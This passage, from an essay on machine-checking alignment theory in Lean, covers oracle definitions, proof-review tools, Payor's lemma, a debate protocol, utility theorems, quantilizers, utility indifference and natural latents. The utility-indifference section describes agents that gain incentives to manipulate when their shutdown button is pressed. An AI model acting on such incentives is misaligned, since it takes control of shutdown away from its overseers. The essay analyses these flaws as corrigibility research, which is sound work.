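    (run O M > p → O M p = 1) ∧ (run O M < p → O M p = 0)
```

The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. The definition leaves the answer open when the probability is exactly p. A careful formalizer might take this for an oversight and change `>` to `≥`:

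```lean
def Reflective' {Prog : Type} (run : Oracle Prog → Prog → ℝ)
    (O : Oracle Prog) : Prop :=
  ∀ M p, 0 ≤ O M p ∧ O M p ≤ 1 ∧
    (run O M ≥ p → O M p = 1) ∧ (run O M < p → O M p = 0)
```

Lean accepts both definitions. To tell them apart, take the contrarian program, which does the opposite of the oracle's answer at ½ and so outputs 1 with probability `1 - O M (1/2)`. The test lemma states that some oracle is reflective for a world in which this is the only program:

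```lean
example : ∃ O : Oracle Unit,
    Reflective (fun Q M => 1 - Q M (1/2)) O := sorry
```

The proof can be filled in with an oracle that answers yes for p below ½, no for p above ½, and either with equal probability at ½. The contrarian then outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, and all the conditions hold.

The lemma is false with `Reflective'`. If the contrarian outputs 1 with probability at least ½, the oracle must answer yes at ½, so the contrarian never outputs 1. If the probability is below ½, the oracle must answer no, so the contrarian always outputs 1. Both cases are contradictory, so no oracle meets the definition.

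Not every test would reveal the mistake. A program that outputs 1 with probability ⅓ whatever the oracle answers has a suitable oracle under both definitions. The contrarian test would miss a different mistake. If the formalizer forgets to require that `O M p` lies between 0 and 1, the test still passes, but the definition allows a "probability" of 5 when a program's probability is exactly p. A lemma stating that every answer has a probability between 0 and 1 would catch this.

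The example also suggests that the full proofs most worth having are an existence theorem and a theorem about what every object meeting the definition must do. With `Reflective'`, a prover would fail to show that a reflective oracle exists for all programs, and could disprove it. But as long as the programs include the contrarian, a theorem of the form "every reflective oracle has property X" would be true for any X, because no such oracle would exist. An existence theorem therefore guards against definitions that are too strict, but definitions that are too loose make existence easier to prove, so a theory needs the second theorem as well. Logical induction has rival versions of its criterion, and each would need both theorems.

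### Tools that show a reviewer what to read

A large project may contain thousands of definitions and lemmas, most of which don't affect what the main theorem means. Yanahama and Sannai's tool, Lean Atlas, picks out those that do. It starts with the definitions used in the theorem's statement, then follows the links from those to other definitions. It ignores anything that appears only inside a proof, because the kernel checks proofs. It also lists every axiom and treats Mathlib as correct.

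For the main theorem of a project on Brownian motion, this cut 227 items to 14. Across three projects with long proofs, the average reduction was 94% to 99%. In a cryptography project that was mostly new definitions, it was only 27%. Alignment theories also introduce many definitions, so they are likely to benefit less than the projects with long proofs. Yanahama and Sannai counted items but did not measure how much time reviewers save.

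LeanTrail, the tool by Venturim and colleagues, starts from the paper and finds up to 20 possible Lean counterparts for each definition or theorem. A language model judges whether any of them has the same meaning, and a separate program checks whether the counterpart or anything it depends on contains `sorry`. The model isn't given the result of that check, so it can't mistake an unproved theorem for a proved one. LeanTrail then labels each item as formalized, stated without a complete proof, partly matched, only planned, or missing.

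On 98 items from three projects, LeanTrail chose the correct label about 92% of the time with either Gemini 3.8 Flash or GPT-6 Sol. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, 17.9% of the items that LeanTrail labeled as formalized were not. With GPT-6 Sol, LeanTrail never made that mistake, but it recognized only about half of the formalized items. These rates are rough because only seven of the 98 items were formalized. For alignment theorems, GPT-6 Sol seems the better choice, because a reviewer can correct an unnecessary warning but may never recheck a statement that the tool has approved.

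### When a bare statement suffices

Open problems are the clearest case for formalizing only the statement, since there is no proof to formalize. Experts can also vet the statement in advance, so that everyone works on the same version of the problem. After an AI-assisted counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture appeared in 2026, a formal proof confirmed that it disproves the version already in *Formal Conjectures*. Some problems require an answer as well as a proof, such as the smallest bound in MAIS-01. The formal statement can include a separate blank for the answer, but a person has to judge what goes there, because Lean would also accept an answer that merely restates the question.

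A formal statement alone is also enough if the theorem has a trusted paper proof and its statement uses only definitions from Mathlib. The main risk is then a mistake in one short statement, which people and AI models can review. Lean FRO accepts such problems for its leaderboard, allows perhaps a page of extra definitions, and prefers problems with a publicly available written solution. Entrants may well supply the proof for free, but the rules require only a correct proof, so anyone who wants readable or reusable code has to arrange for it separately.

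When a theory's definitions are still changing, as in infra-Bayesian logic, usually only the formal statement and test lemmas are worth writing. Each revision could break a full proof, whereas test lemmas are quick to repair and show whether the new definition still behaves as intended.

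## Short results as first projects

A team can machine-check one short result as a pilot before committing months to a theory like logical induction. A few days of work will show whether the team can turn an alignment paper's wording into Lean definitions, how long an expert takes to review them, and whether the team's AI tools can write the proof.

A good first project has a written proof of about a page and needs little that isn't already in Mathlib. It also has an author who will answer questions, because a formalizer often has to choose between interpretations that the paper leaves open. The proof should take little work compared with the rest of the project. *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that Axiom Math's AI prover solved one undergraduate competition problem in 110 minutes, using 7 million tokens and 652 lines of Lean.

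Even a small pilot should use the review process planned for the large project. *Learn then Bet* (2026), a paper on intervening in what AI agents do, puts its assumptions, definitions and theorem statements in one part, with `sorry` in place of the proofs, and the finished proofs in another. A program called Comparator confirms that the statements and definitions match in both parts, so a reviewer can skip the proofs. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* describes a pilot-sized project of 56 declarations whose build fails if any of them starts to depend on a new axiom. The project also makes one assumption about trust. It includes an example that satisfies the assumption and another that violates it, proving that the assumption rules something out.

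### Payor's lemma

James Payor's lemma is about the shortest alignment result worth formalizing. Andrew Critch's post *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb’s Theorem* uses it to show that programs which reason about each other can cooperate. The lemma is:

> If ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

Here ⊢ and □ refer to the same formal system, such as PA. In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, Critch (2023) takes x to be "everyone in the group cooperates". Then □x → x means that the group will cooperate if it can prove that it will, which Critch calls trustworthiness. The lemma's hypothesis is that the group cooperates if it can prove its own trustworthiness.

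The proof uses ordinary propositional logic and two rules about □:

- Necessitation: if ⊢ A, then ⊢ □A.
- Distributivity: if ⊢ □(A → B), then ⊢ □A → □B.

It has six steps:

1. ⊢ x → (□x → x). If x holds, then x follows from anything.
2. ⊢ □x → □(□x → x). Necessitation puts a □ around step 1, and distributivity moves it onto the two sides.
3. ⊢ □(□x → x) → x. This is the hypothesis.
4. ⊢ □x → x. Steps 2 and 3 form a chain.
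5. ⊢ □(□x → x). This is necessitation applied to step 4.
6. ⊢ x. Step 5 is the "if" part of step 3.

Löb's theorem would finish the proof at step 4, because its hypothesis is ⊢ □x → x. Payor's lemma doesn't need Löb's theorem because it has a stronger hypothesis, which the proof uses once to reach step 4 and again to reach step 6. The standard proof of Löb's theorem starts with only ⊢ □x → x, so it uses the diagonal lemma to build an extra sentence that refers to its own provability. It also needs the rule ⊢ □A → □□A. Critch counts about 6 lines for a proof of group cooperation that uses Payor's lemma, and about 18 for one that has to prove Löb's theorem first. Applications may still need self-reference, since a program that reasons about its own behavior has to refer to itself.

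The lemma and its proof fit in a few lines of Lean, with no need for Mathlib:

```lean
theorem payor {S : Type} (imp : S → S → S) (box : S → S) (Proves : S → Prop)
    (weaken : ∀ a b, Proves (imp a (imp b a)))
    (chain : ∀ {a b c}, Proves (imp a b) → Proves (imp b c) → Proves (imp a c))
    (mp : ∀ {a b}, Proves (imp a b) → Proves a → Proves b)
    (nec : ∀ {a}, Proves a → Proves (box a))
    (dist : ∀ {a b}, Proves (box (imp a b)) → Proves (imp (box a) (box b)))
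    (x : S) (h : Proves (imp (box (imp (box x) x)) x)) : Proves x :=
  have trust : Proves (imp (box x) x) := chain (dist (nec (weaken x (box x)))) h
  mp h (nec trust)
```

`S` is the type of sentences, and `Proves a` means ⊢ a. The hypotheses `weaken`, `chain` and `mp` come from propositional logic, `nec` and `dist` are the two rules about □, and `trust` is step 4.

A formalizer could easily leave out the `Proves` in the hypothesis `h` and require only that the implication be true, which would make the lemma false. If x is 0 = 1, then □x → x amounts to "PA is consistent", so □(□x → x) → x amounts to "PA does not prove its own consistency". This implication is true by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, but 0 = 1 is false.

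The Lean theorem covers any system that obeys the listed rules. To apply it to PA, someone has to prove that PA's own □ obeys them, and the Foundation library should already contain most of what that proof needs. Applying the theorem to PA would be a more useful pilot than proving the lemma alone, because it would test whether the team can work with Foundation.

### A debate protocol

Google DeepMind's *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* is a larger project. In AI safety via debate, the judge has less computing power than the AI debaters. The original 2018 theory assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a protocol that limits the debaters as well as the judge. It also covers randomized computations that consult an oracle, which could represent human judgment.

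The Lean project proves that the main protocol is correct. If one debater argues honestly for the right answer, the judge will probably reach it, whatever the other debater does. The theorem assumes that small changes in the oracle's probabilities cause only small changes in the result of the computation. The paper's definition requires this for every pair of oracles, while the Lean definition requires it only for pairs that include the actual oracle. The Lean condition is easier to satisfy, so the theorem is slightly stronger.

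The project formalizes less of the efficiency claim, since it measures time only by counting oracle queries and leaves out memory. This was a sensible way to limit the work, because a full treatment would need a formal theory of Turing machines and their running times. The files separate the definitions, protocol and final theorems from the details of the proof, so a reviewer can find the trusted parts quickly. An outside reviewer, Eric Wieser, still suggested many changes, and the team credits him with making the code much better.

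### The utility theorem and its alignment claims

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem has a textbook proof that, for a finite set of outcomes, needs little more than finite sums. *From Axioms to Algorithms* assigns utility 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. The utility of any other outcome x is the probability α at which the agent is indifferent between getting x for certain and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability α and the worst otherwise. The paper also proves that two utility functions for the same preferences can differ only in their scale and zero point.

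The definitions printed in the paper do not support its claim that the Lean code gives machine-checked guarantees for AI alignment.

One definition contains a safety constraint that, according to the paper, gives provable upper bounds on catastrophic outcomes. For every gamble p that could end in catastrophe, the constraint requires some gamble q that the AI likes at least as much as p. But q can be p itself, so every AI satisfies the constraint, even one that likes catastrophe best.

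The same definition includes a principle of deference to humans. Suppose that whenever people like p at least as much as some gamble r, they also like q at least as much as r. Setting r to p shows that they like q at least as much as p. The principle then requires the AI to like p at least as much as q, which is backwards. The principle would be correct if the code listed human preferences in the opposite order from the AI's, but the paper doesn't indicate this.

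The paper also claims to prove that reward models learned from human comparisons have complete and transitive preferences. The code declares this as an `axiom`, and the axiom is false. In the code, a reward model contains a utility function and a preference relation. The relation follows the utility function only by default, so a user can replace it. For example, the dataset can have one comparison, between two different gambles p and q, and the relation can rank p at least as high as q and hold for no other pair. This model meets all the axiom's conditions, but its preferences are not complete, because the relation doesn't rank p at least as high as itself. If the code always defined the relation from the utility function, completeness and transitivity would follow in a few lines from the ordering of the real numbers.

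Finally, the function that should compute utilities from preferences is a placeholder that returns 0 for every outcome. Yet a comment beside an example that uses the function lists utilities of 0.85 for Apple stock and 0.72 for Microsoft.

The utility theorem does not use these definitions, so its proof is unaffected. `#print axioms` would show the false axiom in any theorem that used it, but would not reveal the problems with safety and deference. A reviewer could find the safety problem by trying to construct an AI that violates the constraint, which would fail because no such AI exists.

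*A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action* (2026), which covers related results in utility theory, handles assumptions better. The project runs `#print axioms` on its main theorems and finds only Lean's three standard axioms. Its other assumptions appear in the theorem statements.

### Aumann's theorem and its assumptions

Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem is about two people who have the same prior probabilities but receive different information. Suppose their updated probabilities for some event are common knowledge, meaning that both people know them, both know that both know them, and so on. Then the two probabilities are equal.

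The company Axiom Math ran its AI prover on the theorem and cleaned up the resulting proof by hand. The code, *Agree to Disagree*, also includes a version in which people believe things with probability at least p instead of knowing them.

The usual proof is short. Let E be the event, and let C be the smallest event that contains the actual state of the world and is common knowledge whenever it happens. Person 1's information divides C into pieces, and their probability for E is the same number, q₁, in every piece. Averaging over the pieces gives μ₁(E | C) = q₁, where μ₁ is person 1's prior. Similarly, μ₂(E | C) = q₂ for person 2. If the priors are the same, then q₁ = q₂.

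Press coverage overstated what the formalization found. *Economists have been teaching an unproven proof for 50 years* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that nobody had mathematically proved the theorem before Axiom Math, although Aumann published a proof in 1976. Scott Kominers, a Harvard economist who worked on the project, told the same reporter, more modestly, that the proof relied on more than people had realized. Philosophers had already noticed some of this. Lederman (2014) pointed out that Aumann's original proof depends on several strong assumptions.

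The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked what the Lean proof had taught that was not already well known. A reader replied in the comments on Aaronson's *50 Years of Aumann’s Agreement Theorem* that the priors need to agree only on the single number μ(E | C), not everywhere. This is correct, but it is a smaller advance than it sounds, because the proof shows that this number is q₁ for one person and q₂ for the other, so assuming that the two numbers agree assumes the conclusion. The exercise does show exactly where the proof uses the common prior.

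Formalization can also remove an assumption. *From Swap Axioms to Weighted Geometric Means* (2026) classifies pricing rules for automated markets. An earlier version assumed a form of path independence, until the Lean proof showed that the main result holds without it. Critch similarly weakened an assumption in Payor's lemma, though without Lean, after first assuming that x was equivalent to □(□x → x) and then noticing that the proof used only one direction of the equivalence.

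A pilot project could keep such accounts systematically. *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory* (2026) describes an audit that traces each assumption either to the source text or to a requirement of the Lean encoding, and reports any other assumption as a departure from the source. A person could do this audit for a one-page result in an afternoon.

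### Three short results to try

The following results have no well-known machine-checked proof. Small Lean projects are easy to miss, though, so anyone planning to formalize one of these results should first search GitHub and Reservoir, Lean's package index.

**The cost bound for quantilizers.** Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2016 as a safer alternative to utility maximizers. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the distribution of actions a person might take. It ranks the actions by utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the expected value of any nonnegative cost is at most 1/q times its expected value under the base distribution.

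The proof takes a line or two, but the definition is easy to get wrong. Suppose the best action has base probability 5%, the only other action has 95%, and q is 10%. The top 10% consists of the best action and a 5% slice of the other, so the quantilizer should choose each half the time. If the definition leaves out the action that straddles the cut-off, the quantilizer always picks the best action. It then picks that action with 20 times its base probability, which violates the bound of 1/q = 10.

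**Utility indifference.** Stuart Armstrong's method from 2010 aims to stop an agent from caring whether someone presses its shutdown button. Let p be the probability that the button is pressed. Let n be the agent's expected normal utility if nobody presses it, and s its expected shutdown utility if somebody does. The method adds n − s to the agent's utility whenever the button is pressed. The expected total is then n, whatever p is:

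```lean
example (p n s : ℝ) : p * (s + (n - s)) + (1 - p) * n = n := by ring
```

The algebra is trivial, but n is a conditional expectation, which requires dividing by the probability that nobody presses the button. If the button is certain to be pressed, that probability is 0, and n is also 0 because Lean defines division by 0 as 0. An agent whose other options all have negative n would then prefer to guarantee its own shutdown. The formal version has to exclude this case or treat it separately.

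A pilot should also prove that the method has a known weakness. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent's normal utility will be 10 or 0. If the button is pressed at random, n is 5. If the agent can have the button pressed exactly when the utility will be 0, n rises to 10, so the agent has a reason to do so. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adds that the method does not ensure that the agent is honest or that the agents it builds will accept shutdown. That paper's own theorem about a single round of an off-switch game would be a natural follow-up.

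Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define shutdown instructability, a form of willingness to accept human correction. One of their theorems gives four conditions under which a "shutdown aligned" system also meets a weak version of this definition. For example, the system must not be certain to shut down in every case, and shutting down must have an expected utility of at least zero. The proof is short, but the definitions compare what happens with what would have happened if the system had shut down, so a formalizer would first need to build a small theory of causal models.

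These are rough guesses at the cost of each, in hours:

| Target | Prerequisites | Definitions | Proof | Review | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantilizer bound | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Utility indifference | 0 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| Carey and Everitt's theorem | 10 | 25 | 15 | 20 | 70 |

Any of the totals could be wrong by a factor of two. The figure for Carey and Everitt's theorem is the least certain, because it depends on how general the causal models have to be.

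### How far a pilot's lessons carry over

A ten-hour project on a result with few prerequisites gives no idea how much work missing prerequisites can take. *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean* (2025) describes a project that set out to formalize one theorem in quantum information and had to build the basic theory of the field to do it. By October 2025 its library had over 1,000 theorems, 250 definitions and 15,000 lines.

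A team can get some idea of upkeep by maintaining a pilot for several months. *Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026) describes an archive of 211 projects that AI agents repair when Lean and Mathlib change. One upgrade broke 100 of the 143 projects then in the archive, and another broke 3 of 148. AI also reviewed submissions to the archive, at a median cost of about 20 cents per report. The median for six reports from a newer service was equivalent to $89. Nobody independently measured how accurate the reviews were. This would be easier to do in a pilot, because an expert can check every definition by hand.

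The lessons about definitions should carry over best to larger projects. The mistakes in *From Axioms to Algorithms* are in definitions only a few lines long, and those projects would have many more places to make them.

Another fair objection is that the easiest results matter least. PA proves that □(□x → x) and □x are equivalent, by a formal version of Löb's theorem, so Payor's lemma gives a shorter proof but no new provable sentences. The shutdown results have more obvious uses, but a formal proof would settle only part of the problem. The philosopher Thornley expects a solution to need conditions on an agent's preferences, a proof that those conditions make it possible to shut the agent down, and a way to train agents that meet them. Lean can check only the proof. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions whether the existing formal results support worries about existential risk,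 which machine-checking them would not settle.

Ranking targets by points per hour would hide this weakness. If the quantilizer bound earned one point for 10 hours of work, it would score 10 points per 100 hours, well above every target in the earlier worked example. It makes more sense to set aside a fixed budget, perhaps 40 hours, for one or two pilots and rank only the larger targets.

The best first project for a team depends on what it plans to do next. A team that wants to work on tiling agents would learn most from connecting Payor's lemma to Foundation, which it will need later anyway. For other teams, utility indifference is probably better, because its proof is one line of algebra and nearly all the work is in getting the definitions right.

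## Finite frameworks: factored sets, Cartesian frames and natural latents

Finite factored sets, Cartesian frames, natural latents and condensation are larger targets than the pilots, but their central results mostly need only finite sets and finite sums, so a formalizer can leave out measure theory and computability. The theories bear on the open questions of what makes part of the world an agent and when two minds must share a concept.

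### Finite factored sets

*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) aims to work out from probabilities alone which variables come before others. It starts from a set of possible outcomes and considers every variable that can be defined on it, whereas Judea Pearl's methods for inferring cause and effect start from a given list of variables.

A variable is a partition of the possible outcomes into groups. If the outcomes are 00, 01, 10 and 11, the variable First groups them by their first bit, Second by their second bit, and Match by whether the two bits are equal. A factorization is a set of partitions, each with at least two groups, such that choosing one group from each always leaves exactly one outcome. First and Match form a factorization. For example, choosing "the first bit is 0" and "the bits differ" leaves only 01. The other factorizations of this set are First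 with Second, Second with Match, and the trivial one, whose only partition puts every outcome in its own group.

A finite factored set is a finite set with a chosen factorization. Suppose the factors are First and Match. The history of a partition is the smallest set of factors that determines it, so First has the history {First}, Match has {Match}, and Second has {First, Match}. Two partitions are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common, so First and Match are orthogonal. One partition comes strictly before another if its history is a proper subset of the other's, so First and Match both come strictly before Second.

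Conditional orthogonality uses histories within a subset E of the outcomes. In Lean, with each outcome written as a list of its factor values, the key definition is:

```lean
def Generates {ι : Type} [DecidableEq ι] {α : ι → Type} (C : Finset ι)
    (E : Set (∀ i, α i)) (X : Setoid (∀ i, α i)) : Prop :=
  ∀ s ∈ E, ∀ t ∈ E, C.piecewise s t ∈ E ∧ X.r (C.piecewise s t) s
```

The Mathlib function `C.piecewise s t` builds an outcome that takes the factors in C from s and the rest from t. The set C generates the partition X within E if, for every s and t in E, this outcome is in E and in the same group of X as s. The history of X within E is the smallest C that generates it. Two partitions are orthogonal given a third if their histories are disjoint within every group of the third.

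Let E be the set of outcomes whose second bit is 0, which are 00 and 10. Taking First from 00 and Match from 10 gives 01, which is outside E. Only the full set of factors generates First or Match within E, so both have the history {First, Match} and they are not orthogonal given Second. This is correct because, once the second bit is known, First and Match each determine the other.

If a formalizer leaves out `C.piecewise s t ∈ E`, First and Match have disjoint histories given Second and are wrongly classified as orthogonal. The four-outcome example is therefore a good test lemma. In the published paper, Garrabrant makes a related mistake when proving some basic properties of conditional histories. He quotes a criterion without the requirement that mixtures stay in E. The properties are still true, but Lean would reject the proof as written.

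### The fundamental theorem and its polynomials

Call a probability distribution compatible if it makes the factors independent of one another. The fundamental theorem states that partitions X and Y are orthogonal given Z if and only if, for every compatible distribution P and all groups x, y and z,

> P(x ∩ z) · P(y ∩ z) = P(x ∩ y ∩ z) · P(z).

This equation says that X and Y are independent given Z. The theorem thus turns a fact about probabilities into one about finite sets.

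The proof assigns a separate variable to each group of each factor and a polynomial to each set of outcomes. In the example, let f₀ and f₁ stand for the two values of the first bit, and m and d for "match" and "differ". The outcome 00 becomes f₀m and 10 becomes f₁d, so E becomes f₀m + f₁d. Replacing each variable with the probability of its group gives the probability of E.

If X and Y are orthogonal given Z, the polynomials split into parts with no variables in common, and the equation above holds between the polynomials themselves. Substituting probabilities then gives independence.

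The other direction takes more algebra. If the equation holds for every compatible distribution, the two polynomial products agree on all positive inputs, so they are the same polynomial. The polynomial for z therefore divides the product of those for x ∩ z and y ∩ z. Because polynomials over the real numbers factor uniquely, each irreducible factor of the polynomial for z divides one of those two. Garrabrant shows that these irreducible factors correspond to blocks of the set's original factors that conditioning on z ties together. No block can then belong to both histories, so X and Y are orthogonal given Z.

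Mathlib already has polynomials in several variables, their unique factorization, and theorems for showing that a polynomial with enough zeros is zero. Most of the work would be matching irreducible factors to blocks, which the paper does by tracking the variables in each term. Mathlib ranks finer partitions below coarser ones, the reverse of Garrabrant's order, so copying the paper's inequalities unchanged would produce false lemmas. Many lines of the paper deal with the empty set, which a first version could exclude. Garrabrant's counts of factorizations provide further tests: 4 for a set of four elements, 61 for six and 1,681 for eight.

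A web search found no Lean version of the theory.

An example shows how the theorem can be used to infer time order. Suppose we infer from the data that First is independent of Match, and that Match is not constant. Second and Match together determine First, so every factor in First's history is in the history of Second or of Match. By orthogonality, none of these factors is in Match's history, so they are all in Second's. The same argument puts Match's history inside Second's. Since Match's history is not empty, First comes strictly before Second.

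Now suppose the bits are two independent fair coins. Match is then independent of each bit, so the argument puts First before Second and Second before First. The contradiction arises because the theorem requires independence in every compatible distribution, but data come from only one, where independence can be a numerical coincidence. Inferring order from data therefore requires assuming that the independence is not a coincidence. Pearl's methods usually need a similar assumption, called faithfulness. Machine-checking the fundamental theorem would not show that the assumption holds in practice.

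A formal version would be more useful for extending the theory to infinite sets, which Garrabrant calls interesting and important but leaves for later. Many of the definitions could be extended in several ways. A researcher could remove the finiteness assumption from the Lean files and see which lemmas fail. Garrabrant also suggests applications to embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about.

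### Cartesian frames

*Cartesian Frames* (2021) defines a Cartesian frame as a decision matrix whose entries are worlds in a set W instead of payoffs, with one entry for each pair of agent and environment options. A morphism from frame C to frame D maps C's agent options to D's and D's environment options to C's. For any agent option a in C and environment option e in D, pairing a with e's image in C must give the same world as pairing a's image in D with e.

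Morphisms give one way to compare what agents can do. If there is a morphism from C to D, then D's agent can guarantee anything that C's agent can guarantee:

```lean
structure Frame (W : Type) where
  Agent : Type
  Env : Type
  run : Agent → Env → W

structure FrameHom {W : Type} (C D : Frame W) where
  g : C.Agent → D.Agent
  h : D.Env → C.Env
  same : ∀ a f, D.run (g a) f = C.run a (h f)

theorem guarantee {W : Type} {C D : Frame W} (m : FrameHom C D) (S : W → Prop) :
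    (∃ a, ∀ e, S (C.run a e)) → ∃ b, ∀ f, S (D.run b f) :=
  fun ⟨a, ha⟩ => ⟨m.g a, fun f => by rw [m.same]; exact ha (m.h f)⟩
```

If option a keeps the world in S whatever C's environment does, its translation `m.g a` does the same in D. Swapping agent and environment in every frame reverses the direction of every morphism. This basic result also has a proof about a line long.

Results like these are mostly routine to formalize, because the definitions are clear and the proofs mainly unfold them. Cartesian frames are also exactly Chu spaces, which category theorists already study, so the mathematics is less new than the terminology. A formalizer would do better to write a general file on Chu spaces and add the agent vocabulary on top, after checking that nobody has already done this.

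The framework's relevance is also limited. Levine wants definitions of goals and beliefs precise enough to measure them in an AI system, but a frame includes neither goals nor beliefs. Writing down a frame requires first deciding where the agent ends and the environment begins. The frame can then describe what the agent could do, but it can't be used to test whether a trained network contains an agent.

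### Natural latents

A latent is an unobserved variable that a model uses to explain observations. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about observables X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different latents. It asks when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses.

The answer depends on two conditions, each with an error measured in bits. The entropy H(A | B) is the average uncertainty left about A once B is known, and the mutual information I(A; B | C) is how much learning A reduces uncertainty about B, on average, once C is known.

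- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent Λ. The error is I(X₁; X₂ | Λ). Wentworth and Lorell write this as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.
- Redundancy: each observable alone determines Λ. The errors are H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂).

A natural latent meets both conditions, exactly or approximately. The standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to estimate it, and the details of two distant chunks are roughly independent once the temperature is known.

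The main lemma is that any latent Λ that mediates determines any latent R that is redundant. Let ε be the mediation error of Λ, and let ε₁ and ε₂ be the redundancy errors of R. The paper proves its bound with diagrams, but for two observables a direct calculation is enough:

> H(R | Λ) = I(R; X₁ | Λ) + H(R | X₁, Λ)
>
> ≤ I(R, X₂; X₁ | Λ) + ε₁
>
> = I(X₂; X₁ | Λ) + I(R; X₁ | X₂, Λ) + ε₁
>
> ≤ ε + ε₂ + ε₁

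For example, let Λ be the unknown bias of a coin, with every bias equally likely, and let X₁ and X₂ be two batches of 1,000 flips. Let R be the majority result in the first batch. The flips are independent given the bias, so ε is 0. The first batch determines R, so ε₁ is also 0. The second batch usually has the same majority, and Wentworth and Lorell calculate that ε₂ is about 0.058 bits. The bias therefore determines R to within 0.058 bits. Their general bound counts the larger redundancy error twice, which gives 0.12 bits. They leave the sharper figure as an exercise.

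By the translation theorem, Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent is natural. If it is natural, it is redundant, and Bob's latent mediates by assumption, so the lemma applies. Conversely, if Alice has the guarantee, it must hold when Bob's latent is X₁ or X₂, since each trivially mediates. Her latent must then be a function of each observable, which is the redundancy condition.

A formal statement has to include a joint distribution over the observables and both Alice's and Bob's latents, which Wentworth and Lorell leave implicit. The latents belong to separate models, so the entropy of one given the other is otherwise undefined. The calculation uses only how each latent relates to the observables, so the bound holds for any joint distribution that agrees with both models. Drawing the observables first, then drawing each latent separately from its own model given the observables,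 produces one such distribution.

I would also skip the paper's diagrams in a first formalization. They rely on general rules for combining Bayesian networks (graphs that show which variables depend on which). Formalizing those rules would require a theory of such graphs, and the two-observable theorem doesn't need one.

### Entropy and divergence in Lean

The calculation uses conditional entropy, conditional mutual information and their chain rules, which split the information in a pair of variables into two terms. In October 2025, Mathlib had only part of this. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (Degenne, 2025) reported that Mathlib had conditional independence and a definition of KL divergence, but few of the divergence's properties. Entropy was in a separate project, which Terence Tao and others had built to formalize a proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture in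 combinatorics.

A year later, formalized information theory had improved but was still scattered across projects. *Aligning Information Theory and Formal Verification* (Yan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes Mathlib's information theory as incomplete and notes that the Freiman–Ruzsa project covers entropy and mutual information for up to three variables. Three should be enough here, because a formalizer can treat a pair such as (R, X₂) as one variable. Rocq has a more developed library for classical information theory, infotheo.

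Yan and colleagues built a Lean library for finite sets of symbols and used it to prove the rate–distortion theorem, which gives the least data needed to store a source at a given level of error. They define entropy as a finite sum of real numbers, and mutual information as the KL divergence between the joint distribution and the product of its marginals. KL divergence can be infinite, so it has a different number type in Lean from entropy. For this reason, the library also includes a real-valued version of mutual information. The natural latents calculation adds entropies to mutual information, so anyone formalizing it would need to choose one version and use it throughout.

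They checked the definitions and statements before AI helped complete the proofs. They also found that recent AI-written proofs in information theory are hard to reuse, and that AI models typically start from scratch for each new result. A shared set of finite entropy lemmas would therefore be useful well beyond alignment.

### A failed proof and its replacement

The redundancy condition is strict because each observable must determine the latent. A stochastic natural latent Λ only has to meet a weaker condition, that once one observable is known, the other gives little more information about Λ. The errors are then I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) and I(Λ; X₂ | X₁). According to *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, these latents are relatively easy to look for in data, by finding three variables that each mediate between the other two. The post claimed that whenever a stochastic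 natural latent exists, so does a deterministic one, with errors at most a constant factor larger. This would let researchers find the weaker kind and still use the translation theorem.

The proof was wrong. It relied on a lemma about resampling, which replaces a latent with a fresh draw based on one observable. In October 2025, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a numerical counterexample to the lemma, and then a term in the proof's series expansion that did not shrink as the argument required. The theory's developers had seen similar counterexamples but attributed them to numerical error. They now thought it more than 80% likely that the flaw was fatal to a large part of the theory. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) soon proved a version of the lemma with a different measure of error, but the original claim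 remained open.

In August 2026, after about a month of work with AI models, one of the developers posted a Lean proof of the claim for two finite observables. The proof shows that some deterministic latent has total error at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic one. The failed proof had given a factor of 9. Other people, also using AI, reduced the factor to 96 and then to below 7. An explicit example shows that it must be greater than 2.

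The statement also had an unusually good check, because another researcher had already formalized the conjecture by hand without seeing the new version. A short piece of Lean code connected the two formalizations, so the proof now establishes both statements. A later extension covers any number of observables. Its author reviewed and approved the definitions before noticing that the theorem covered only a weaker form of redundancy, in which all the observables but one together determine the latent. The author has since added the intended version.

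This is the best evidence so far that machine-checking can help an alignment theory. A Lean proof settled a claim whose paper proof had failed, and gave people a fixed statement to improve on. It did less to explain why the theorem is true. The first proof was so unwieldy that its author declined to write it out in prose, and a constant of 1,771 offers little insight. One contributor to the later proofs also doubted that the problem was especially important to the wider research programme.

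The larger doubt is about the assumptions. The translation theorem requires Alice and Bob to agree exactly on their predictions. The theory's developers have shown that when two distributions differ by a small KL divergence, their natural latents can differ by much more. Real minds agree only approximately, so the theorem cannot yet guarantee that a person and an AI system share a concept. Many observables also have an exact natural latent only in special cases, and the approximate theorem guarantees little if the errors are large.

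### Condensation

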